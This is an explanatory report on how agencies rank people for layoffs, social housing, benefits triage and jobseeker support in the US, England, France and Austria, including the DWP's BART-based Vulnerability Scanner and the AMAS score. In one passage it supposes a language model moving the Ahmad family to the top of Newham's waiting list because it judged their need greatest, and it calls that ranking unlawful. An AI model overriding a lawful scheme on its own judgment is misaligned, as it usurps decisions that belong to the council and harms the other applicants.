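US agencies have software called AutoRIF for these rankings. It is an updated version of a decades-old Pentagon program that had seen little use in recent years, according to The Independent's *DOGE plans to roll out new software to speed up job cuts*. In February 2025, WIRED reported that engineers from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, were modifying it. Kunkler (2025) wrote in *Seems a bit DOGE-y* that AutoRIF was designed to assist human decision-makers and that it was unclear how the engineers had changed it.

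Four unnamed sources told Reuters that by May, developers at OPM had built a web-based version that identified targets for layoffs much faster than the existing manual process (*DOGE-led software revamp to speed US job cuts*, published by DZRH). Three of the sources said it had been renamed the Workforce Reshaping Tool. There appears to be no public evidence that the tool contains a language model.

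Faster software doesn't make the records more accurate. According to Raw Story, a former government personnel official told WIRED that OPM guidance requires agencies to confirm all the data manually and lets employees examine the registers. The 2026 rules still allow anyone who receives a layoff notice to inspect the complete register. D could find the wrong rating that way, but only after receiving the notice.

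### The health department layoffs

On 1 April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told about 10,000 employees that they were losing their jobs. Seven of them sued, alleging that HHS had relied on inaccurate personnel records. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set out their claims in its January 2026 ruling in *Jackson v. Kennedy*. All seven allege that their notices showed lower performance ratings than they had received, and five say that their competitive area was wrong or incomplete. One plaintiff, aged 68, says she had won several performance awards and lost her job just short of the five years' service she needed for a pension.

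The employees argue that the faulty records lowered individuals' places on the retention registers and made whole offices look weak, and therefore more likely to be cut. HHS replies on its website that in most cases it abolished entire offices, so the ratings and service dates printed on the notices were not a factor. If that is true, the registers did not affect who lost their jobs in those offices. The reply is weaker against the claim that bad data influenced which offices to close, and "in most cases" means the ranking may have mattered in other offices.

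Judge Beryl Howell allowed the claims against the agencies to proceed and dismissed those against individual officials as duplicates. At this stage, a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so she has not decided whether the records were wrong or whether anyone lost a job because of them. To win under the Privacy Act, the employees must prove that they would have kept their jobs if the records had been accurate, and that the agencies acted intentionally or wilfully.

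For somebody in D's position, it would be simple to test whether the rating error caused the job loss by correcting the rating, running the ranking again and seeing whether D stays. That isn't possible where an agency closed the whole office and ranked nobody. On intent, the plaintiffs quote the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who said that the department had cut staff it should have kept and had always planned to reinstate some of them. The government says he was talking about whole divisions, not personnel records.

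The case is still open, and the parties have until 12 March 2027 to gather evidence. Two of the seven plaintiffs dropped out in March 2026, and the claims against one agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, ended the same month, according to the docket on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jackson v. Kennedy* page.

HHS sent 1,760 notices instead of 982 in a separate round of layoffs during the October 2025 government shutdown. An HHS official told a court in California that "data discrepancies and processing errors" were the cause, according to Bloomberg Government's *Health Department Accidentally Laid Off Nearly 800 Workers* (2025). These errors affected who received a notice and don't show that anyone was ranked incorrectly. HHS withdrew the mistaken notices and in November also reinstated the remaining 954 employees, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS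 reinstates all workers laid off during shutdown*.

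## Social housing waiting lists in England and France

Councils and non-profit landlords let social housing at below-market rents, and far more households apply than get a home. Jeanbrun (2025), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires économiques*, a report to the French National Assembly, counted 2.76 million households waiting in 2024, up from 1.9 million in 2015. Ranking applicants is harder than ranking employees for dismissal because a household can need a home for several reasons at once, such as overcrowding, illness and violence, and its circumstances may change during years of waiting. English law allows councils to rank applicants by a very simple rule, while French law requires many local authorities to use a point scheme.

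### Who gets preference in England

Every council in England must have an allocation scheme and may let homes only in accordance with it. Section 166A of the Housing Act 1996, headed *Allocation in accordance with allocation scheme*, requires the scheme to give "reasonable preference" to five groups:

- people who are homeless
- people to whom a council owes certain duties under homelessness law
- people in insanitary, overcrowded or otherwise unsatisfactory housing
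- people who need to move on medical or welfare grounds, including disability
- people who would suffer hardship, or cause it to others, if they couldn't move to a particular part of the district

The section doesn't rank the five groups and gives no method for comparing two households in the same group. A scheme may give additional preference to people with urgent needs, and since 2012 it has had to do so for some members of the armed forces, veterans and bereaved spouses whose housing needs are urgent. When choosing between people in the preference groups, a council may also consider their finances, behaviour and local connection to the district. Household size matters mainly through overcrowding. Waiting time isn't a listed factor, but the list isn't exhaustive, and the council decides the remaining principles.

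*Local authority allocation schemes*, a guide by the housing charity Shelter, describes two main ways councils turn this duty into a ranking. A points scheme gives points for each category of need and often for time spent waiting. A banding scheme sorts applicants into a few broad levels of need, which is easier for applicants to understand and for the council to run. Many households share a band, so the scheme also needs a rule for choosing between them, and waiting time is an obvious candidate.

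Applicants have a right to find out how the scheme is likely to treat them and which facts about them the council has taken into account. They can also ask for a review of a decision about those facts.

### Ahmad v Newham

In *Ahmad, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Newham* (2009), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, considered how simple a scheme can be. Mr Ahmad, who had chronic depression, lived with his wife and four children in a two-bedroom flat in east London. One child had serious physical disabilities and another had allergies and a behaviour disorder, and each was said to need a separate bedroom. The family had been on Newham's list since August 1999.

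Newham let about three quarters of its homes by inviting applicants to bid for them. Around 95% of these went to people in a single band, which contained everyone who met at least one of the statutory preference criteria. If several of them bid for the same home, it went to whoever had been in the band longest. The remaining quarter went by direct offer, partly to households in two narrow categories of extreme need. A household could qualify for one on medical grounds only if someone's condition made it "impossible" to stay in their present home. The other gave points to households with several members who needed to move, but counted overcrowding only if it met a very strict statutory test. The Ahmads' flat was seriously overcrowded but did not meet that test.

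Mr Ahmad's lawyers challenged the scheme itself rather than asking the court to give him a house. They argued that it was unlawful because it didn't rank households within the band by how serious their needs were, and in particular didn't count the combined effect of several needs. A family with three serious problems could rank below a family that had one milder problem but had joined the list a month earlier. Two lower courts agreed, and the Court of Appeal called the scheme "plainly an insufficient mechanism" for finding the people in greatest need.

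All five Law Lords disagreed, partly because of the wording of the Act. Under the Act, councils must give the listed groups preference over other people, but a scheme "may" set priorities within those groups. Lord Neuberger thought it would be odd to read a duty into a section that so plainly gave councils a choice. A government paper from 2000 had also recommended broad bands rather than points.

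The other part concerned whether the scheme was irrational. Lord Neuberger admitted that it was "rough and ready" but found it clear, cheap to run and transparent. Finer bands would require more value judgments, which the council would have to keep checking as people's circumstances changed. Lord Scott added that however many bands a council creates, it still has to choose between households in the same one, and leaving that choice to officials would invite accusations of favouritism. Baroness Hale pointed out that when a court gives more weight to one factor, it gives less to all the others, and so harms applicants who are not in court to object. Councils that used points had faced challenges too, some for schemes that were too rigid and others for how they had distributed the points.

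Software can recalculate thousands of scores overnight, so the arithmetic is no longer much of an obstacle, although somebody still has to check the facts. The objection about value judgments is as strong as ever, because no software can work out how many years of waiting a child's disability should equal. Lord Neuberger also considered waiting time hard to manipulate. Roth's example of doctors who put fetuses on the transplant list shows that it isn't always, but Newham counted waiting time only from when a household qualified for the band, which made it harder to join early just in case.

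The Lords also rejected a complaint that Newham let up to 5% of the homes in its bidding system to existing tenants who simply wanted to move, holding that reasonable preference does not mean absolute priority.

Dave (2009) wrote in *Ahmad*, a post on the blog Nearly Legal, that the Lords had largely destroyed the earlier case law and that councils would be delighted. However, Baroness Hale suggested that a scheme might still be irrational if it put small families before large ones, outsiders before residents, or the newest applicants before those who had waited longest. A scheme must also comply with discrimination law, and Madge-Wyld discusses such challenges in *Allocation schemes and unlawful discrimination*. The Lords were interpreting section 167 of the Act, which section 166A has since replaced for England. Section 166A kept the five groups and the word "may", so the main argument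 still applies.

### Judging a ranking by individual need

If experts rated how badly each household on Newham's waiting list needed a home, their ratings might have almost no correlation with the council's ranking. That would be a good reason to criticise the policy, but it wouldn't show that the council had broken the law, because the law didn't require it to rank households by individual need.

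If Newham gave a language model its allocation scheme and the model moved the Ahmads to the top because their situation was the worst, the ranking would look humane but be unlawful. A separate clause in the scheme allowed housing officers to make exceptions for special cases, but the model would have had no authority to make exceptions itself.

German courts ask whether a dismissal is defensible and may not care how the employer reached it. English courts largely let the council choose its scheme, but the council must then follow it. A great many rankings of the same households are lawful before the council chooses, but once it has adopted a rule as simple as Newham's, usually only one is lawful for each home.

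### The French priority groups

Article L441-1 of France's Construction and Housing Code lists the people who must get priority for social housing. Jeanbrun counts fifteen categories. They include disabled people and families caring for them, families with a child under 18 in an overcrowded home, people in unfit or temporary accommodation, victims of domestic violence, people leaving prostitution, young adults leaving care, and people returning to work after long unemployment.

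In France, people with a recognised enforceable right to housing (DALO) have first priority, according to the ministry's brochure *L'attribution des logements locatifs sociaux* (2023). Once a mediation commission has recognised this right, the prefect, who represents the state locally, has three or six months to find the household a suitable home. English allocation law gives nobody a comparable right. Baroness Hale stressed in *Ahmad* that an applicant can insist only that the council consider the application properly under a lawful scheme.

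Bodies that help finance the homes, including the state, local authorities and an organisation that houses employees, can each propose tenants for a share of them. Each must use at least a quarter of its proposals for people in the priority groups. They normally put forward three applications for each vacant home, and a commission run by the landlord chooses between them. If the prefect proposes a DALO household, the commission considers no other application.

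French politicians disagree about who should be on the priority list and who should decide. In January 2025 a bill proposed adding everyone in work. The committee examining it dropped this and instead cut the categories other than DALO to four, with extra priority for households with children. Jeanbrun, who had argued for the original text, objected that one of the four, "vulnerable" people, was far too vague. According to Marpinard's *Projet de loi logement* (2026), talks between the two houses of parliament on a different housing bill broke down on 2 December 2026 over whether mayors should be able to veto allocations. Public Sénat's *Logement* (2026) reports that this bill may now fail to pass before the 2027 presidential election.

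### How French authorities score applications

In France, a 2018 law requires more than 400 local authorities, mostly groups of municipalities, to score every application for social housing, a process called *cotation*. The Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2019-1378 du 17 décembre 2019* (2019) sets out the rules. Each authority chooses its criteria and their weights, but the criteria must reflect the statutory priorities, and the authority must apply them uniformly. Applicants have a right to know the criteria, the weights, their own score and how it compares with the scores of others seeking a similar home.

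The score is only an aid to the decision. The housing ministry's leaflet, *La cotation des demandes de logement social* (2023), says that the score must not lead to automatic selection of tenants. The commission also has to consider other factors, such as the social mix of the neighbourhood. An authority that let a model pick the tenant from the scores alone would be ignoring this guidance, even if the model had added up every point correctly.

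Parliament postponed the original 2021 deadline to 31 December 2023, and most authorities missed it. DREAL Pays de la Loire, a regional state office, had already said in *Système de cotation* that it would be "pragmatic" about the date. By June 2026, 116 of 424 authorities had a scoring system in public use in the national registration system, 37 were testing one, and 271 had none there, according to DREAL Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur's *5ème comité de pilotage régional de la réforme des attributions* (2026). Jeanbrun had put the number in operation at about 150 in January 2025. Coverage seems to have grown little since then, though the two counts may not use the same definition.

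Agam's *La cotation de la demande de logement social en Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur* (2026) compared 18 scoring grids from the region around Marseille and Nice. Each grid must include 17 criteria and can add others from a national list of 38, plus up to 10 of its own. The average grid has 36 criteria, and Nice's has 52.

The weights can also conflict with the priorities in the code. Regional guidance recommends 100 points for DALO status. But in Nice, points for local ties, such as living in the municipality, outweigh those for DALO status by three to one, and state officials have warned that such weights can disadvantage the most vulnerable applicants. If a DALO household from elsewhere and an otherwise similar local household were compared by score alone, Nice's grid could put the local one ahead. The rule that the prefect's DALO candidate faces no competitors reduces this effect. Still,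 as with the US statute and regulation on veterans, a model told to apply the code might rank applicants differently from one told to apply the grid.

### One flat, three households

Bayeux Intercom, the authority for the Bayeux area in Normandy, publishes a grid that adds these points, among others, to those for the statutory priority groups.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Overcrowded home | 35 |
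| Single parent with dependent children aged 21 or under | 35 |
| Little money left to live on (three levels) | 45, 25 or 15 |
| Separation or divorce | 25 |
| Essential worker, such as hospital staff | 35 |
| Volunteer firefighter | 20 |
| Each year on the waiting list, up to a limit | 5 |

Suppose three households want the same flat. F and G are couples and H is a single parent. Each has two young children and lives in an overcrowded home, and all three need the same number of bedrooms. F has waited eight years, G five and H two. The money G has left to live on puts it in the lowest of the three levels. The households are alike on everything else that either scheme counts.

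Under Newham's scheme as it stood in 2009, overcrowding would put all three in the main band, and none would qualify for a direct offer. F would get the flat, with G next and H last. The Bayeux grid scores below omit the compulsory points for overcrowded families with children, which are the same for all three.

| Household | Overcrowding | Single parent | Money | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
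| G | 35 | 0 | 45 | 25 | 105 |
| H | 35 | 35 | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| F | 35 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 75 |

F drops from first place to last. F's eight years of waiting are worth 40 points, five fewer than G gets for lack of money alone. H overtakes F because being a single parent is worth as much as seven years on the list. The order stays the same wherever Bayeux sets the limit on points for waiting, because a lower limit would take at least as many points from F as from the others.

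The two rankings also differ in legal force. F is first on Newham's list and so gets the flat, provided that F bids for it and no household with a direct offer wants it. In Bayeux, G's 105 points are only advisory, and the commission could still choose F or H. Evaluators can therefore check a model's ranking for Newham directly against the correct one. For Bayeux, they can check the scores, but a commission that chooses H hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

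### Simple and detailed schemes compared

The main argument for a detailed scheme is that it takes combined needs into account. If one of H's children became disabled, H would stay last in Newham's band unless the case met the strict tests for a direct offer. In France, disability is a compulsory criterion, so H would get more points and might overtake G.

Even a long grid can fail to account for how needs interact. The Ahmads' flat was worse for them than for most families of six because two of the children were said to need rooms of their own. A scheme that adds up points gives the same number for a disability whether the family lives in two rooms or five. A grid can address this by listing a combination of needs as a separate criterion. Bordeaux Métropole's *Grille de cotation de la demande de logement social* (2023), for example, lists overcrowding with at least one child separately from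 ordinary overcrowding. But each addition makes the grid longer and gives staff another fact to check.

A simple scheme like Newham's is much easier to check, because anyone who knows when F, G and H entered the band can work out who should get the flat. The Bayeux ranking also depends on reliable figures for each household's income and expenses. If G's remaining money were actually in the highest of the three levels, G would lose 30 points and fall behind H.

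Landlords in Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur verify the facts in different ways. Some check every criterion and its supporting documents, some check only the highest-ranked candidate, and others look only at the documents that regulations require. Checking only the highest-ranked candidate catches people who were given too many points, but it misses a household that ranks low because the office failed to record a disability, since nobody opens its file. Staff also have to enter information for the local criteria by hand, and the region's housing bodies have suggested reducing the number of criteria.

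Applicants can find some of these errors themselves. In its FAQ, Bayeux Intercom tells people who disagree with their score to compare their file with the published grid and report anything missing. This is an advantage over a system in which officials weigh each case privately, but it works best for people who can follow a long table of points and have their paperwork in order.

The simplicity of Newham's scheme disadvantaged families like the Ahmads. Although the scheme used a queue, officials still had to judge who had a medical need to move and whose condition made staying "impossible", and those decisions could matter more than years of waiting.

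As with German dismissals, a language model would add little to the arithmetic but could help read the supporting documents, particularly in the files that nobody now opens. If it overlooked the disability certificate of H's child, however, the total would still add up correctly, and a landlord who checked only G's file would not notice the mistake.

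## Deciding which benefit claimants and jobseekers are helped first

Benefit offices and job centres can't help everyone at once, so they also rank people, often by deciding whose case to open first. This is usually called triage. For US food aid, who comes first depends on a short calculation. Britain's benefits department has to find people in urgent need among thousands of letters a day. Austria's employment service calculated each jobseeker's chance of finding work, and planned to give those with the lowest chances less access to its most expensive programmes.

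### Food aid within seven days

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, helps poor US households buy food. Federal rules require states to serve some eligible households faster than others. According to the State of Oklahoma's policy manual, the office must decide the case and issue the benefits within seven calendar days if a household meets any one of these tests:

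- its gross monthly income is under $150, and its liquid resources, such as cash and bank balances, are no more than $100
- its members are destitute migrant or seasonal farm workers with no more than $100 in liquid resources
- its gross monthly income and liquid resources together are less than its monthly rent or mortgage plus a standard allowance for utilities

The Missouri Department of Social Services' *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Manual* had the same dollar limits in August 2026, as did *Expedited Food Stamps*, a county web page archived in 2008. Prices have risen a good deal since 2008, so a household now has to be poorer in real terms to pass the $150 test. The rent test has kept up better with prices because rents have risen too.

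Suppose B has lost the job and applies for a family of five that qualifies for SNAP. B receives $900 in final wages this month, the family has $350 in the bank, the rent is $1,100 and the utility allowance is $400. The income is far above $150, but income and savings together come to $1,250, less than the $1,500 for rent and utilities, so the family must get its benefits within seven days. If it had $700 in the bank, the total would be $1,600 and the family would have to wait for the ordinary procedure.

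B's three children don't affect this calculation, except that a larger family probably pays more rent. B's age and years of work don't affect it either. The rule is a threshold, like the Norwegian bank's exemption for staff over 55, so it doesn't rank the households that meet it.

A spreadsheet can apply these tests, and a language model should be able to, provided it has the right version of the rule. Missouri subtracts any court-ordered child support the household pays before it applies the $150 limit, so someone there who earns $400 and pays $260 in support passes if they have no more than $100 in the bank. Small differences in wording matter too. Oklahoma, Missouri and Montana all accept a household with exactly $100, but Colorado's *Expedited SNAP Desk Aid* (2025), a summary for caseworkers, gives the limit as "below $100". That is probably loose wording, since the federal rule applies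 in Colorado too, but a model that had only the desk aid could turn away a household with exactly $100.

Seven days leave little time to check documents, so Colorado postpones all verification except proof of the head of household's identity. If B's family had $700 in the bank but B reported $350, the office would do the sum correctly and still give the family priority by mistake. In Montana, a household must also complete an interview within seven days of applying to get the faster service. A family that misses the interview call can lose its priority even though its finances qualify.

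### Finding vulnerable people in the post

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) receives about 25,000 letters and other documents a day that aren't on its own forms. It calls them whitemail. An AI tool, the Vulnerability Scanner, picks out letters from people who may need urgent help so that staff can deal with those people first.

The scanner has no rule as exact as the $150 limit for deciding whom to pick. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, DWP defines vulnerable people broadly, as those with complex needs who require additional support to access benefits. The scanner looks for eight themes, including financial hardship, domestic abuse, suicide and self-harm, and misuse of drugs or alcohol. Suppose a claimant writes to ask when a payment will arrive and mentions that the gas has been off for a week. The letter never uses the word "hardship", so the scanner has to infer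 it from that one remark.

DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, an official record published in November 2025, explains how the scanner works. Software converts the scanned letter, including any handwriting, into text and removes personal data. A language model called BART then compares the text with each theme. Its developers trained it on pairs of sentences to predict whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Here the letter replaces the first sentence, and the second is a statement such as "this person is in financial hardship". If the model's confidence that the statement follows is high enough, the letter goes on a daily list with that theme. For one invented letter in DWP's presentation slides, the model detected health conditions, financial hardship and disabilities with 91% confidence.

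An analytics team checks the list and passes it to the teams that handle the claims. Their staff can open the original letter and decide whether to act. Letters not on the list go to another tool, which sorts them by subject, such as a change of address.

### How accurate the scanner is

DWP names the measures it used to test the scanner but gives no results. The two that matter most here are precision, the share of flagged letters that come from vulnerable people, and recall, the share of vulnerable people's letters that the scanner flags.

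The developers tested the model on at least fifteen invented letters per theme, some publicly available examples and two real letters with personal data removed. DWP says the model handled them all without failure. But the developers also used these letters to set the confidence thresholds, so a perfect result on them is weak evidence of accuracy. Fifteen letters is also a small sample, since a model that misses one letter in ten would still get all fifteen right about 21% of the time.

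Once the scanner was running, staff reviewed its output every day, and DWP reports that precision improved as they adjusted the thresholds, but not whether recall did. Reading the flagged letters shows how many are false alarms, but not how many urgent letters the scanner missed. Finding that out would require reading a random sample of the unflagged letters. The French landlords who check only the highest-ranked applicant's file have the same problem. If 500 of the 25,000 daily letters came from people in urgent need, a recall of 90% would still leave 50 of them off the list.

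DWP points out that the scanner doesn't affect anyone's entitlement to benefits, and the record therefore offers no way to appeal. DWP also keeps all its existing procedures alongside the scanner, so a person whose letter it misses should be no worse off than before. That is a reasonable defence if there are enough staff to handle the flagged letters and keep up the existing procedures, but otherwise every letter that moves forward delays another.

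DWP's statement that the data contain no protected characteristics is harder to accept. Disability is a protected characteristic in British equality law, and the scanner found it in the sample letter. DWP may mean only that the software removes names and similar details. Removing them protects privacy but makes it difficult to check whether the scanner misses more letters from some groups, such as people who write little English.

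BART has about 406 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than the models behind current chatbots. A newer model would probably process A's letter better, but DWP would still need to measure its recall.

### What critics asked, and where the scanner stands now

Mel Stride, then the minister in charge, said that the technology "massively outperforms human beings", according to the Big Issue. There appears to be no published comparison to support this, although a machine can process 25,000 letters faster than people can. The charity Turn2us replied that many people already distrust the way DWP uses such technology. The legal charity Public Law Project complained in *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* that the 2023–24 report didn't make clear which tools the department was using and contained very little about whether they might discriminate. The Independent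 reported in early 2025 that the scanner was still in use and that claimants weren't told about it, which worried welfare experts.

The November 2025 record identifies the model and the contractor, Accenture, and describes the tests. It lists an equality analysis among the reviews DWP carried out but does not report what the analysis found. Both tools were in live use at the time.

DWP has since extended the idea to the online journals in which people on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, exchange messages with staff. The journals receive about two million messages a month, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025). The software gives each message a weight and marks it urgent if the weight is above a chosen threshold. Staff used to flag messages by hand, which took more than 24 hours. They can still flag messages the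 software missed, and DWP can use those flags to retrain the model. The letter scanner seems to lack a similar supply of missed cases.

### The Austrian jobseeker score

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing a scoring system known as AMAS in 2016. The system sorted unemployed people by their chances of finding work without a subsidy. It estimated each person's short-term chance (at least 90 days' work within seven months) and long-term chance (at least 180 days' work within two years). People with a short-term chance above 66% went into the high group, those with a long-term chance below 25% went into the low group, and everyone else went into the middle group.

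Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, published an example of the formula for the short-term forecast. It is a logistic regression, which adds up a number for each characteristic and converts the sum s into a chance between 0 and 100%:

chance = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The starting point is a man under 30 with Austrian citizenship and no more than compulsory schooling. He does service work in a region with a good job market, has had a job for at least three quarters of the past four years, and has no care duties or health impairment. His sum is 0.10, which gives a chance of 52%. The table changes some of his characteristics and keeps the rest the same.

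| Change | Added to the sum | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 52% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | 49% |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 35% |
| Woman | −0.14 | 49% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.29 | 45% |
| Health impairment | −0.67 | 36% |

Care duties lower the chance only for women. If B otherwise matches the starting point, having three children reduces B's chance from 46% to 42% as a woman but leaves it at 49% as a man. A, who is 58, has the lowest chance of the five employees, at 35% as a man and 32% as a woman, and E has the highest. The formula covers only the last four years, so C's twenty years of service count for no more than four.

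Age, children and a severe disability all count in a person's favour under German dismissal law, but here they can lower the score, even though both systems reflect the assumption that older people struggle to find work.

The numbers in the formula are averages from past cases. They may reflect how employers treat women and older applicants as well as anything about the applicants themselves. They also don't give anyone's exact score. Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2022) explain in *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen* that, in practice, the system divided past clients into small sets with the same combination of characteristics. If 25 out of 50 people in a set had found enough work, the system gave a new client with that combination a 50% chance. There were 81,000 possible combinations, and about 49,000 had no past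 cases at all. The developers merged sets that were too small.

Among people with complete records, 4% were in the low group when they became unemployed and 32% were in the high group (39% of men but only 21% of women). After a year without work, 45% were in the low range. So A might well have started in the middle group and dropped out of it later.

When the developers checked the forecasts against actual outcomes, the forecasts were right for 85% of the people in the low group at the start of unemployment. The other 15% found at least six months' work within two years.

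### What each group was to get

The AMS planned to give people in the high group little help because it assumed they would soon find work anyway. It planned to give the middle group the most contact with advisers and access to almost every programme. The low group would mainly get counselling from outside organisations, which cost less than the AMS's training and employment programmes. In 2020 a wage subsidy for an employer who hired a jobseeker cost about €4,450 per person, and a temporary job in a non-profit project about €9,200.

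According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the low group still had access to 90–95% of the measures and missed out only on expensive specialised training. People in an existing target group for support could get that support whatever their score.

The AMS argued that a limited budget should go where it works best. In a short explanation of the system, it said that outside counselling for the low group would free its own advisers' time for people with middling chances and for finding jobs for everyone. The score would give advisers a second opinion. These are good reasons if expensive programmes do little for people with poor chances, but the AMS had not tested whether they do.

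Critics saw the plan as a way to cut spending on the people who found it hardest to get work. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) described the system in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* as a means of making austerity politics effective.

Eppel and colleagues then tested the assumption behind it in a study for the Vienna Chamber of Labour and the trade union federation. They worked out which group people unemployed between 2014 and 2017 would have been in if the score had existed. They compared participants in four expensive programmes with similar people who hadn't taken part, and followed them for up to five years.

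Wage subsidies and temporary jobs in non-profit projects clearly helped the low group more than the middle group. Grants for course fees raised employment by about the same number of percentage points in both groups. Only training by outside providers raised employment by more percentage points in the middle group, and even then the low group's gain was larger relative to its chances of employment without the training.

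Organisations representing employees paid for the study, and comparisons of this kind can mislead if participants were more motivated than non-participants in ways the data don't record. Still, the study is much better evidence than the impression it contradicts. Eppel and colleagues suspect that the AMS had looked at how many participants later found work. That number will be higher in the middle group even if a programme has no effect, because people in that group find work more easily anyway.

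### Need and expected benefit

Ranking by need puts first the people who would be worst off without help, while ranking by expected benefit puts first those who would gain the most from it. Suppose A, B and E are unemployed and the AMS has one wage subsidy and one training place to give. The chances of finding work in this table are invented but follow the pattern that Eppel and colleagues found.

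| Jobseeker | Without help | With a wage subsidy | With a training course |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 28% |
| B | 45% | 60% | 60% |
| E | 70% | 75% | 75% |

A comes first for both the subsidy and the training course if the office ranks people by need. If it ranks them by expected benefit, A should still get the subsidy, which raises A's chance of being in work by 20 percentage points and B's by 15. B should get the training course, which raises B's chance by 15 points and A's by eight. An office that looked only at who ends up in work would pick E for either programme, although E gains least from both.

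So need and expected benefit conflict over the course but not over the subsidy. If the aim is to get as many people as possible into work, B should have the course. Someone who thinks the worst-off should be helped first could reasonably send A instead, and a more accurate forecast would not settle the disagreement. The caseworker with one housing place in *Budgeting Discretion* faces the same choice.

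Austria's public employment service (AMS) has to spend money economically, but it must also make sure that suitable support is available to groups at particular risk of unemployment. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's highest administrative court, recounts the lower court's summary of these duties in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023). Whether outside counselling is suitable enough is open to argument. A model told to follow this law would need information on how the AMS balances the two duties, because the statute doesn't give either a weight.

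It would also need different information for each. A's file contains most of what a model needs to judge how badly off A is, but neither the file nor the AMAS score shows what a course would do for A. Even a perfectly accurate score would only approximate the first column of the table and leave the other two blank.

A score like this doesn't have to disadvantage the people with the poorest chances. According to Eppel and colleagues, most other countries with such forecasts use them to find people at high risk of long-term unemployment and help them sooner. Under that rule, the same score would move A from the back of the queue to the front.

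### The court cases

The Austrian courts considered whether the score was compatible with data protection law. In August 2020 the data protection authority banned the system from 1 January 2021, the day advisers across the country were due to start using it. The authority thought the AMS lacked a sufficient legal basis for the score. It also feared that advisers might simply adopt the result, which would make it the kind of automated decision that European law restricts. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht, the federal administrative court, lifted the ban in December 2020.

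The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that decision in December 2023. It accepted that the AMS could use these data, including health data, to assess people's chances. But two weeks earlier the European Court of Justice had ruled, in a case about credit scores, that a score can count as an automated decision if it largely determines what the person using it does. The lower court therefore had to find out how much the score would influence advisers, even though they formally made the final decision.

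On 1 September 2025 the Bundesverwaltungsgericht again ruled for the AMS. According to PPC Land, it found that advisers had to interview every jobseeker and were allowed, or even obliged, to depart from the score when their own assessment differed. The software couldn't overwrite their corrections, and each office monitored whether advisers were routinely accepting scores. Advisers were also supposed to consider factors the score left out, such as motivation, debts and housing problems.

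The authority had cited experts who said people tend to follow an algorithm's recommendation, but the judges saw no sign that AMS advisers would. Compulsory use never began, so the court had to rely largely on guidelines, training and plans for supervision. Figures on how often advisers changed a score, and for whom, would have been stronger evidence.

Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal. There appears to be no public record of a later ruling. By the time the AMS won, the ban had already forced it to delete everything connected with the system. It lost almost all of a project worth about €2.5 million, as its head, Johannes Kopf, explained in VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. Kopf said the AMS would not revive the system, and that today one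 would probably use AI instead of regression.

Using a language model would make the reasons for a score harder to find. Anyone who reads the published formula can see that it deducts 0.15 for a woman's care duties and nothing for a man's. A language model might also rate B lower for being a mother, but critics would have to test for this, for example by giving the model B's file twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's.

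## Language models ranking homeless households in St. Louis

American cities have far more homeless people applying for housing than homes available, and federal rules require cities to rank applicants by need. In two studies, language models ranked real households in St. Louis, Missouri, based on the questionnaires that local services use to assess need.

### The duty to put the most vulnerable first

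The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) funds housing for homeless people through local planning bodies called Continuums of Care. The federal rule in HUD's *CoC Interim Rule Excerpt* (2020) requires a shared local system for assessing what individuals and families need that complies with HUD's notices. The 2017 notice on these systems is meant to help communities prioritize the people most in need, according to NAHRO's *HUD Publishes Coordinated Entry Requirements for Homeless Assistance Programs*. All Chicago reports that ten times as many households in Chicago go through the assessment as get housing.

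Each community writes its own criteria, which HUD says must be specific, definable and public, and, as in England, must then follow its own scheme. Communities recently gained more freedom when HUD's *Withdrawal of Notice on Prioritizing Persons Experiencing Chronic Homelessness* (2025) ended guidance on whom to serve first in permanent supportive housing, which combines a lasting home with support services. The 2017 notice still applies, according to the Regional Task Force on Homelessness' *New HUD Guidance* (2026). Barnett's *Homelessness Agency Shuffles Project List to Include More Housing* (2026) reports that a court struck down parts of HUD's new funding rules in November 2026. That ruling concerns which projects get money, not which households come first.

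NCCEH's *Coordinated Assessment Exchange* (2017), a presentation for local services in North Carolina, says that communities may not prioritize people for belonging to a protected class, which includes having a specific diagnosis or disability. Permanent supportive housing is open only to disabled people and families with a disabled member, but a particular diagnosis isn't supposed to decide who among them comes first. In practice, the rule is hard to apply. During the pandemic, HUD let communities give priority to people at high risk of severe illness from COVID-19, and one of the two scores in St. Louis uses questions about diabetes, severe asthma and heart disease. A model that moved someone up the list for having diabetes might be following the local scheme or breaking the federal rule.

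### The VI-SPDAT

More than a thousand North American communities have used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool) to rank homeless people. It has separate versions for single adults, families and young people. Staff with little training ask where a person usually sleeps, when they last had a stable home, whether they have been attacked since becoming homeless, and whether they have recently tried to harm themselves. A fixed table turns the answers into points.

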